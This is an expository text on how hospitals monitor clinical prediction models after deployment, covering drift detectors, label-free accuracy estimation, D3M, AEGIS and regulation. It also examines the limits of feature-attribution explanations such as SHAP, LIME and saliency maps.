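These tests often flag harmless changes. Suppose the average age in the department rises by two years, with a standard deviation of 20 years. The largest gap is about 0.04, twice the cutoff for batches of 10,000, so the test will almost always detect the change, even though the alert may be as accurate as ever. Larger batches make this worse because the test then detects even smaller changes. The tests can also miss a shift that lowers the model's accuracy, because the same readings can come to carry a different risk while the inputs look exactly as they did before.

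In hospital data too, patients can change without a matching change in a model's accuracy. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore and colleagues tested detectors on chest X-rays from around the time COVID-19 appeared. They concluded that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to notice that the data have changed, and that the detectors' success depended heavily on the number of images. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri and colleagues studied a model that predicts deaths among inpatients in Toronto. Some shifts, such as a move between community and academic hospitals, did harm the model's performance. Retraining the model when a detector found a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

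### Estimates of accuracy without labels

A hospital can also try to estimate accuracy directly, using a method called average thresholded confidence. Developers first use labelled past cases to set a cutoff for the model's confidence. Suppose the model was right about 900 of 1,000 validation patients. The developers choose a cutoff, for example 0.62, that the model's confidence exceeds for exactly 900 of those patients. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 for only 820 of the next 1,000 patients, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method assumes that the share of patients above the cutoff stays equal to the share the model gets right, though these need not be the same patients.

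Confidence-based performance estimation assumes that the predicted risks are correct. Suppose an alert fires for 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% and does not fire for 900 with a predicted risk of 2%. The hospital would expect 30 true alerts, 70 false alerts, 18 missed cases and 882 patients correctly not flagged. The estimated accuracy is 91.2%, the positive predictive value is 30% and the sensitivity is 30/48, or 63%. The method can estimate all the usual performance measures, but the estimates are only right if the risks are calibrated for the new patients, and a shift often damages calibration first.

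No method can estimate a model's accuracy before outcomes are known without an assumption about the labels. Suppose two hospitals use the same model and each sees 1,000 patients, and the two sets of readings are identical. At each hospital, the model predicts sepsis for 100 patients, at 80% risk, and no sepsis for the other 900, at 2% risk. At hospital A, 80 of the 100 and 18 of the 900 have sepsis, so the model's accuracy is 96.2%. Near hospital B, ambulance crews have begun giving antibiotics, which the records don't show, and only 20 of the 100 have sepsis, along with 18 of the 900. Accuracy there is 90.2%, and the positive predictive value is 20% instead of 80%. A monitoring program receives identical data from both hospitals, so it must give both the same accuracy estimate, which will be wrong by at least 3 percentage points at one of them.

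One possible assumption is that the relation between readings and outcome hasn't changed. The program can then estimate the model's error rate on new patients by reweighting the old labeled records to match them. If the model was wrong about 10% of patients under 80 and 20% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 10% to 40%, its error rate should rise from 11% to 14%. This method doesn't work if the new patients have no counterpart in the old records.

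Another assumption is that only prevalence has changed. The invented alert, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, fires for 0.80*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) of all patients at prevalence *p*. If it fires for 16.3%, the prevalence must be 2%. With 10,000 visits, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0.9% to 3.1%, so the hospital could tell that sepsis had become less common than the original 5%. However, the alert would fire just as often if prevalence had stayed at 5% and specificity had risen to 87%. In the first case 10% of alerts are correct, and in the second 25% are. Telling the two cases apart requires labels, but a reviewer could provide enough of them by checking a few hundred charts.

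### Detectron and D3M

Another approach is to measure how much models disagree with each other. As with ensembles, disagreement tends to be greater where training data are scarce. If models that fit the training records equally well start to disagree much more than usual about new patients, the model in use may be making more errors.

Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) trains extra models to agree with the original on its training data and disagree with it on a new batch. It flags the batch if the extra models can disagree with the original more there than on patients like those in the training data. Each check therefore needs the training data and another round of training. This is a problem for a hospital that bought its model from a company, because privacy rules may prevent the company from sharing the records.

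Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method that needs neither. They call it D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), and it has three steps:

1. Train. The developers build the model with a last layer that produces a bell-shaped distribution of logits for each patient instead of a single set. The model's official prediction is the class with the highest probability, averaged over that distribution.
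2. Record the usual disagreement. The program draws a batch of familiar patients who weren't used in training. For each patient it draws logits from the distribution, converts them to probabilities and picks a label at random according to those probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of patients whose random label differs from the official prediction. The program repeats this *K* times for the batch and keeps the highest rate. It then does the same for many more batches and stores all the maxima.
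3. Compare in use. The program gathers an equally large batch of new patients, calculates their maximum disagreement in the same way and raises the alarm if the result is among the top 10% of the stored values, or whatever share the hospital has chosen.

For example, in a batch of 20 familiar patients, three sets of random labels might differ from the official predictions for 2, 4 and 1 patients, so the maximum disagreement is 4/20, or 20%. If 90% of the stored maxima are below 30% and the next 20 patients produce a maximum of 45%, the program raises an alarm. At that setting, a hospital that checked weekly would get about five false alarms a year even if the model had not become less accurate.

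The random labels also limit what D3M can detect. Before any temperature scaling, a patient's expected disagreement is one minus the model's confidence. D3M therefore measures something close to average confidence, so it won't detect a model that becomes less accurate while staying confident. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and tolerates harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the labels, and the example of the two imaginary hospitals shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

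The table shows how often five detectors raised an alarm in two tests where the model had become less accurate. In the heart-disease test, the model is moved between hospitals with different patients and record-keeping. The other test uses Camelyon17, a collection of pathology slides of lymph nodes that may contain cancer, which hospitals stain and photograph differently. The column headings give the number of new cases in each check.

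| Detector | Heart disease, 10 | 20 | 50 | Pathology slides, 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

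The researchers set the false alarm rate at 10%, so a detection rate near 0.10 is no better than guessing. On the slides, both disagreement methods detected most of the shifts with only 10 cases, while the ordinary shift tests mostly needed 50 cases or still missed many shifts. D3M did about as well as Detectron without using the training data.

D3M was unstable on the heart disease data. Its detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20, and its standard deviation over ten training runs was 0.19, 0.28 and 0.33 for the three batch sizes. A hospital would install only one trained monitor, and with a mean detection rate of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.33, it could easily get one that misses most harmful shifts. Detectron's reported spreads on the same data were much smaller, about 0.04 or 0.05, but they may not reflect differences between training runs at all, because they almost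 exactly match the sampling error expected from 100 yes-or-no checks.

D3M also needs careful tuning. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if its temperature is set too high, it raises an alarm on all data, so its detection rate is perfect but it is useless as a monitor. They kept the false alarm rate on familiar data below 10%, but a hospital would have to choose the settings before it had seen any harmful shift.

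Both tests in the table contain only harmful shifts, so a detector that flagged every change would get a perfect score. A third test, on hospital records from general internal medicine, also includes harmless shifts. The model predicted death within 14 days. When the researchers split the data by time, they trained the model on records from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods after that. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. When they split the data by age, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients of other ages. Performance clearly dropped when that share was large, and every method detected the drop.

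The simple shift tests also caught the large, harmful shift, so D3M's advantage over them was that it raised no alarm when nothing was wrong. That helps staff who have to investigate every alarm a great deal. But the evidence comes from one set of records over a few fairly stable years, and the age split was artificial. It would be more convincing if D3M had also raised no alarm during a large but harmless change, such as a new hospital wing that brought in many more patients of a familiar kind.

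### Stress tests before launch

Developers can test a model without new labels by creating the shift themselves. If they darken labelled photographs of moles, the original diagnoses still apply, so they can measure how much accuracy the model loses. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, a program that uses a language model to plan such tests for image classifiers. The user supplies the classifier and some labelled images, and describes where the hospital will use it. Two copies of the language model debate which performance measures and image changes matter in that setting, until a moderator ends the debate. The program then runs hundreds of tests and writes a report in under ten minutes, for less than 50 US cents.

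Its main demonstration uses a prize-winning melanoma classifier, which the user planned to run on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. It worked best when the mole was centred and slightly enlarged. It was also overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.11. Kuhn and Buettner then tested it on photographs from other hospitals, with uneven light and off-centre moles, and its AUROC dropped by over 15%. The drop fits the predictions, but the new photographs differed in many ways at once, so the test can't confirm each cause separately.

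ModelAuditor's written report also needs checking. It stated that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means that the classifier misses more than half, and even at 0.59 it misses about two in five.

The researchers report that retraining as the program recommended recovered only 15% to 25% of the lost performance across the three medical settings. For cancer detection on pathology slides, they trained four networks on images from four hospitals and tested them on a fifth, where the AUROC was 7% lower on average. Retraining with artificial variations in staining recovered up to 15% of that loss, about one point of AUROC, and did better than retraining with a standard set of variations.

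A stress test can only cover changes that someone thinks of and can imitate. For example, altering an image's pixels won't reproduce a new disease or a new treatment policy. *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report v2*, from a UK programme on regulating medical AI, concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't sufficiently represent performance in real use.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Even prompt and complete labels can give a wrong estimate of a model's accuracy once clinicians act on its predictions. Suppose the invented alert predicts septic shock, a dangerous collapse in blood pressure, and fires for 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without early treatment. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those 40 cases. The records now show 10 true alerts and 90 false ones, so the alert's positive predictive value appears to be 10% instead of 40%, and it would appear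 even lower if the treatment worked better.

Retraining on these records could undo the benefit. The new model would learn that such readings carry a 10% risk, which might be too low for an alert. Doctors would then no longer give these patients early treatment, and the rate of shock would return to 40 in every 100.

Counting only untreated patients is an obvious remedy but can cause false alarms, because these patients mostly have a low predicted risk, as Feng and colleagues found in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (2022). In the example, doctors might leave 20 of the 100 patients untreated because they look well. If 2 of the 20 go into shock, the alert again appears to be right only 10% of the time. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still be valid if the hospital compares patients with similar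 predicted risks and characteristics, provided that the records include the doctors' reasons for treating or that the bias stays constant over time. The second condition is hard to defend in the months after a launch, when doctors are still learning how far to trust the alert.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can also do harm while its accuracy holds steady or even improves. In an invented example, a cancer clinic gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. After two years, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second are alive, and a model that predicts survival from tumour growth has an AUROC of 0.60. To spare patients with a poor outlook the burden of treatment, the clinic then stops giving radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours, although it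 helps those patients most. Now only 10 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive, 30 fewer than before. The AUROC rises to 0.77 because survival now differs more between the two groups, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would record an improvement.

Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for these patients and only 10% survived. But if the developers mistook this for ordinary drift and retrained the model, the new version would predict 10% survival, be perfectly calibrated and seem to justify withholding the treatment. Stable calibration isn't a sign of benefit either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, using it hasn't changed the outcomes it predicts, so it has been useless for treatment decisions.

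To find out whether a model helps patients, a hospital has to compare outcomes with and without it, ideally in a randomized trial. Such evidence is very rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study in *PLOS Digital Health* of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early December 2025. The study linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials and found only three devices that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

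### Who monitors models in 2026

In practice, hospitals do much of this work themselves. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes two large US health systems. Inova Health, in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. It used to track them in spreadsheets and rely on vendors' performance reports, which were hard to compare. Mount Sinai, in New York, has more than 100 uses of AI and a separate assurance lab, which tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards. Both have adopted a commercial platform to track their models, though Mount Sinai is still testing whether it reduces the work.

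Most hospitals probably do less. Pew's *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive monitoring. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* summarizes interviews with 27 US health leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organizations with purchased AI tools, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders reported having a dedicated place to test them. Some leaders also used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fits the workflow, which wouldn't reveal a loss of accuracy.

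Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that none of the 12 studies in a recent review reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee a model after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors in development. Yesil does not name the review, so the figure is hard to check. A study may also omit a monitoring process that exists, particularly if it is about how the model was built.

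Hospitals have little guidance on how to monitor their models. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous. Two years later, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still lists basic questions for future research, including which measurements should trigger action and how to check calibration when labels are late or scarce.

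AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, turns such choices into fixed rules. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues described it in a March 2026 preprint, *AEGIS*, and the Greek news site Newsbeast dates the journal version, in *npj Digital Medicine*, to 13 October 2026. The framework permanently holds out one set of labelled cases as a benchmark and collects new cases in another. At each round, developers retrain the model and AEGIS returns one of four decisions about the new version: approve, approve with extra monitoring, send to clinicians for review, or reject. It compares each version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version, because otherwise ten updates that each lost one point of accuracy could all pass as negligible.

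A separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if that version's performance on new cases falls below a safety floor or too far below its performance on the benchmark, or if the data have shifted a lot. A hospital may learn at the same time that the old version is at risk and that no acceptable replacement exists.

Afdideh and colleagues simulated 11 rounds using public intensive-care records of 20,336 patients and a model for sepsis. AEGIS approved eight versions and gave each of the other decisions once. It rejected the last version because its sensitivity was 0.428, well below the floor of 0.65, and also raised an alarm about the version in use. Two rounds earlier, a major shift in the data had set off another alarm, although the new version passed every check. A large shift is enough to set off the alarm, so AEGIS can also react to harmless changes. Experts have to label new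 cases before AEGIS can measure performance on them, so it organizes the response to a decline but doesn't remove the wait for labels. The simulation applied the rules to stored data with illustrative thresholds and provides no evidence that AEGIS would make patients safer.

### What the rules require

In the United States, manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they intend to make to a model and how they will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025. Only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices authorized by the end of 2024 had such a plan, according to Carvalho (2025).

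The FDA's system for reporting harm is poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic assessment of the system for AI devices. According to Afdideh and colleagues' summary, Babic and colleagues found 943 adverse events for 823 devices from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the system could not properly assess whether the devices were safe and effective. Reports describe events such as injuries or malfunctions, and a distribution shift doesn't count as one. If a sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, each additional missed patient looks like an ordinary difficult case.

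Some models are outside this system. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that the FDA never cleared the Epic Sepsis Model because hospitals used it as decision support software, and only the hospitals' own governance applied to it.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems in use, and Article 43(4) lets them make changes without a new assessment if they planned and documented those changes in advance. By Cognizant's account, Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The hospital must also report serious incidents immediately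 to the provider and the authorities. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, because a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

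## What a feature-level explanation says

Many clinical alerts, including COMPOSER, list reasons beside the score. These reasons usually come from a feature attribution, an explanation that divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs. If a patient's score is 50 points above a reference value, the attribution might assign 30 of those points to lactate and 20 to blood pressure.

Some models are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. In a points score, a lactate above 2 might add two points and a heart rate above 90 one point, so a nurse can check the total by hand. A person can also read a small decision tree or a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure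 alone. Nobody can read a neural network or hundreds of combined trees this way, so developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program calculates after the model is trained.

A post-hoc explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its prediction, even when the prediction is correct. A faithful explanation reflects the model's actual computation, and a plausible one matches what clinicians expect. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, notes that an explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, some models that detect a collapsed lung rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. For such a model, a heat map that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible. A map that highlights the edge of the lung is plausible but unfaithful, and it is more dangerous because it looks like a good explanation.

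### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a popular attribution method for patient records. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

The program needs a value *v*(*S*) for every subset *S* of the inputs, namely the model's score when only those inputs are known. With *N* as the set of all *n* inputs, the credit for input *j* is

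*φ*ⱼ = Σ_{*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*j*}} [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

This is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, recording how much the score changes when *j* is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

Suppose the invented sepsis alert uses only lactate and blood pressure, and scores risk as a percentage. The score is 10% when both readings are normal, 30% when only lactate is abnormal, 20% when only blood pressure is abnormal, and 60% when both are abnormal. For a patient with both abnormal readings, the two readings can be considered in either order.

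| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%, a property known as completeness. On its own, the lactate would add 20 points and the blood pressure 10. The remaining 20 come from the combination, and the Shapley rule splits them evenly. A bar labelled "lactate +30" therefore doesn't show that a third of its value depends on the blood pressure. It also doesn't show that the score would fall by 40 points, from 60% to 20%, if the lactate were normal.

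With 40 inputs there are about 1.1 trillion subsets, so the software normally estimates the values from a sample of them.

### What the numbers depend on

A model usually can't run with inputs missing, so the program has to fill them in. The example used readings from a single reference patient whose readings were normal. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares versions of the method that differ in how they fill in missing inputs. Two other rules are common. The marginal rule takes the missing readings from randomly chosen past patients, and the conditional rule takes them only from past patients who share the known readings.

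Suppose that 16% of past patients had both abnormal readings, 4% had only a high lactate, 4% had only a low blood pressure and 76% had neither. The model's average score for them is 19.2%. If only the high lactate is known, the marginal rule fills in a low blood pressure 20% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36%. But 80% of past patients with a high lactate also had a low blood pressure, so the conditional rule gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54%. The same steps for blood pressure lead to these attributions:

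| Fill-in rule | Starting score | Lactate | Blood pressure | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal patient | 10% | +30 | +20 | 60% |
| Marginal | 19.2% | +24.4 | +16.4 | 60% |
| Conditional | 19.2% | +21.4 | +19.4 | 60% |

The patient and the model are the same in every row, yet lactate's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2.

The conditional rule can credit an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose a simpler alert gives 50% for high lactate and 10% otherwise, and ignores blood pressure. In the same population, the conditional rule gives lactate 20 points and blood pressure 12, because low blood pressure makes high lactate more likely. The marginal rule gives blood pressure zero. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), it always gives zero to an unused input.

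*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes a different weakness in the marginal rule, which can create implausible cases because it ignores how readings go together. It might combine a newborn's weight with an adult's blood pressure, and the model's score for such a patient is little more than a guess. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, show that two models can agree on every realistic case and still get different marginal values because they differ on unrealistic ones. The marginal rule is still the usual choice because the conditional rule is much harder to estimate. The marginal rule is also the better choice for identifying which inputs the model uses.

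The choice of reference population can change the sign of an attribution. If a model adds 0.2 points per year of age, independently of the other inputs, the marginal value for age is 0.2 times the difference between the patient's age and the average age in the reference population. For a 70-year-old patient, age contributes +4 points in a department where the average age is 50, and −2 points on a geriatric ward where it is 80. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a neutral reference may not exist.

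When inputs are correlated, the division of credit among them is partly arbitrary. Suppose an alert receives every lactate result twice, from a bedside analyser and from the laboratory, and the two values always match. One version of the alert uses only the bedside value, another only the laboratory value, and a third their average. All three give every patient the same score, but the marginal rule assigns all the credit to the bedside value in the first version, all of it to the laboratory value in the second, and half to each in the third. Each attribution is faithful to its own model. Retraining could easily turn one version into another, which would change the reasons shown on the screen but not the scores.

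Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that importance rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public data sets. This is a preprint by independent researchers, so the percentage needs confirmation, but the lactate example shows that the problem is real. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models, which leaves interchangeable inputs tied. Another option is to credit groups of correlated inputs, which *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports with a mathematical result. In the two-reading example, "signs of shock, +50" would avoid the arbitrary split, although the 50 would still depend on the reference patient.

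### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly for patients close to the one in question. It has four steps:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record. For an image, it divides the picture into patches and hides some of them in each copy.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are more like the original.
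4. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's scores and reports the weights as the explanation.

LIME's result depends on how widely the copies vary. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk for any lactate up to 4 and 50% above that, and the patient's lactate is 3.5. If the copies range from 3.2 to 3.8, the model gives them all a 10% risk, and LIME gives lactate a weight of zero. If the copies are spread evenly from 1.5 to 5.5 and LIME weights them equally, the best-fitting line rises by about 14 percentage points per unit of lactate. Neither result shows the jump at 4, which a doctor treating this patient would want to know about.

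### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heat map over the image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The program runs the image through the model, works backwards from the score to find each pixel's gradient, and colours the pixel by the gradient's size.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can miss an important region. Suppose the score rises by one point per unit as a patch gets brighter, stops rising at a brightness of 1, and the patch has a brightness of 2. The gradient is zero, although blacking out the patch would remove a full point. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image *x*′ to the real image *x*:

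IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ](*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*

Starting from a black patch, the average gradient is ½ and the change in brightness is 2, so the patch gets the full point. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, and they depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the change in brightness is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels can never receive credit. This is a serious limitation for a chest X-ray with a collapsed lung, where the escaped air looks dark.

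Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), one of the most common methods in radiology, works with the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer produces many small grids, each showing how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image. If the grids are 7 × 7 and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can't outline a small nodule.

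### Do saliency maps reflect the model?

A faithful saliency map should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They compared a trained network's maps with maps from the same network with random weights, and they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures that look much like saliency maps.

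The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps (averages over noisy copies of the image) changed a great deal when a network was randomized layer by layer, starting from the output. But when the method multiplied each gradient by the pixel's brightness, the outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible throughout, because multiplying by the image preserves its outlines whatever the network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Some of the others produced maps that looked very similar but could be told apart by numerical measures, which is of little help to a radiologist who sees only the picture.

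*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a trained and a random network may both produce maps of that object. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. This weakens the case against particular methods, but passing the test doesn't make a map trustworthy. Even a program that coloured pixels at random would pass if it used the network's weights to seed the random numbers.

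Another test checks whether the map's hottest point falls inside the area that experts marked. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a mammography study in which it did so in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM and in 30% and 35% for two related methods. These are poor results for a display that is supposed to point to the lesion. But a miss alone doesn't show that the map is unfaithful, since the model may have used something outside the lesion, and a hit doesn't prove that the map is faithful. The test measures plausibility, unless the researchers know independently which part of the image the model used.

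Developers have rarely run tests of either kind. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021, which found that only one of the 179 studies that included explanations formally measured their quality.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs.

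The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four data sets. For a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several cases. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both used large patches (rank correlation 0.90), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

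Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model adds 3 points per unit of lactate, and a patient's lactate is exactly average. The gradient is 3, while the Shapley value is zero because the reading doesn't move the score away from the average. Both numbers are correct, and they would mislead only a clinician who interpreted both as "importance".

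People often have no sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses about how to resolve a conflict were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing. If a radiologist picks the map that fits the diagnosis, the map can't serve as a check on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose, but methods that agree can all be wrong, for instance if each gives no credit to a black region that the model relies on.

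### Impossibility theorems

Even a perfectly calculated attribution may not show how the score would change if the patient's readings changed. When a model has only one input, completeness means that the attribution equals the score minus the average score. Suppose two alerts use only lactate, and both have an average score of 10% and a score of 60% at a lactate of 4. Both attributions are 50 percentage points, but at a lactate of 4.5 one alert's score may rise while the other's falls.

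Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. It covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Suppose a user tries to tell from the attribution whether the score rises or falls as one input increases. In the worst case over all the models that the user can't rule out,

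sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to detecting whether the model responds to an input at all.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value and that some of the reference data lie outside that range. It also assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour near the patient with freely chosen straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. This excludes linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

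A worst-case result might not apply to the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight public data sets. They moved one input by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. None of the data sets contained patient records, and the methods might do better on a hospital model whose output changes more smoothly.

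Günther and colleagues extended the criticism to decision trees in 2025. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which models could have produced the prediction, and they measure this by how well the remaining models could fit random labels. SHAP values are not informative if the user knows only that the model is a tree of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate each training patient in a tiny region and still produce any given SHAP values by varying its predictions elsewhere. They become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. A developer could therefore make an explanation more informative by disclosing limits on the model's complexity. But an explanation is informative in this sense if it rules out any models at all, which may still be far too little to help a clinician.

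Many people use SHAP to judge how a score would change, but its purpose is to divide the score up, so these results are a fairer criticism of that use than of the calculation. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the results. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as its reference and fill-in rule. This would help readers understand the number, but it wouldn't add the missing information about the model's behaviour.

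Changing the lactate and running the model again is a more reliable way to find out how the score responds to lactate than reading a feature-level explanation. For one input, a screen could show the score at ten different values almost instantly. Testing combinations of inputs takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark could take about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the models that do, without false alarms, even if the model's output can't change abruptly.

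### The case for models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations of this kind, which she described as "misleading and often wrong", in words that Günther and colleagues quote. The case for using directly interpretable models in high-stakes decisions can be set out as follows:

1. An explanation of a complex model has to be much simpler than the model, or nobody could read it.
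2. It therefore leaves out some of the model's behaviour and may mislead clinicians about some patients.
3. Clinicians can't tell from the explanation which patients those are.
4. If a readable model predicts as well, a hospital has no reason to accept this risk.

The main objection is to the condition in the last step. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate, while *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes the supposed trade-off as increasingly contested. Epic's second sepsis model was more complex and more accurate than its first, but hospitals could also retrain it on their own records, so its complexity may not explain the improvement. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same data.

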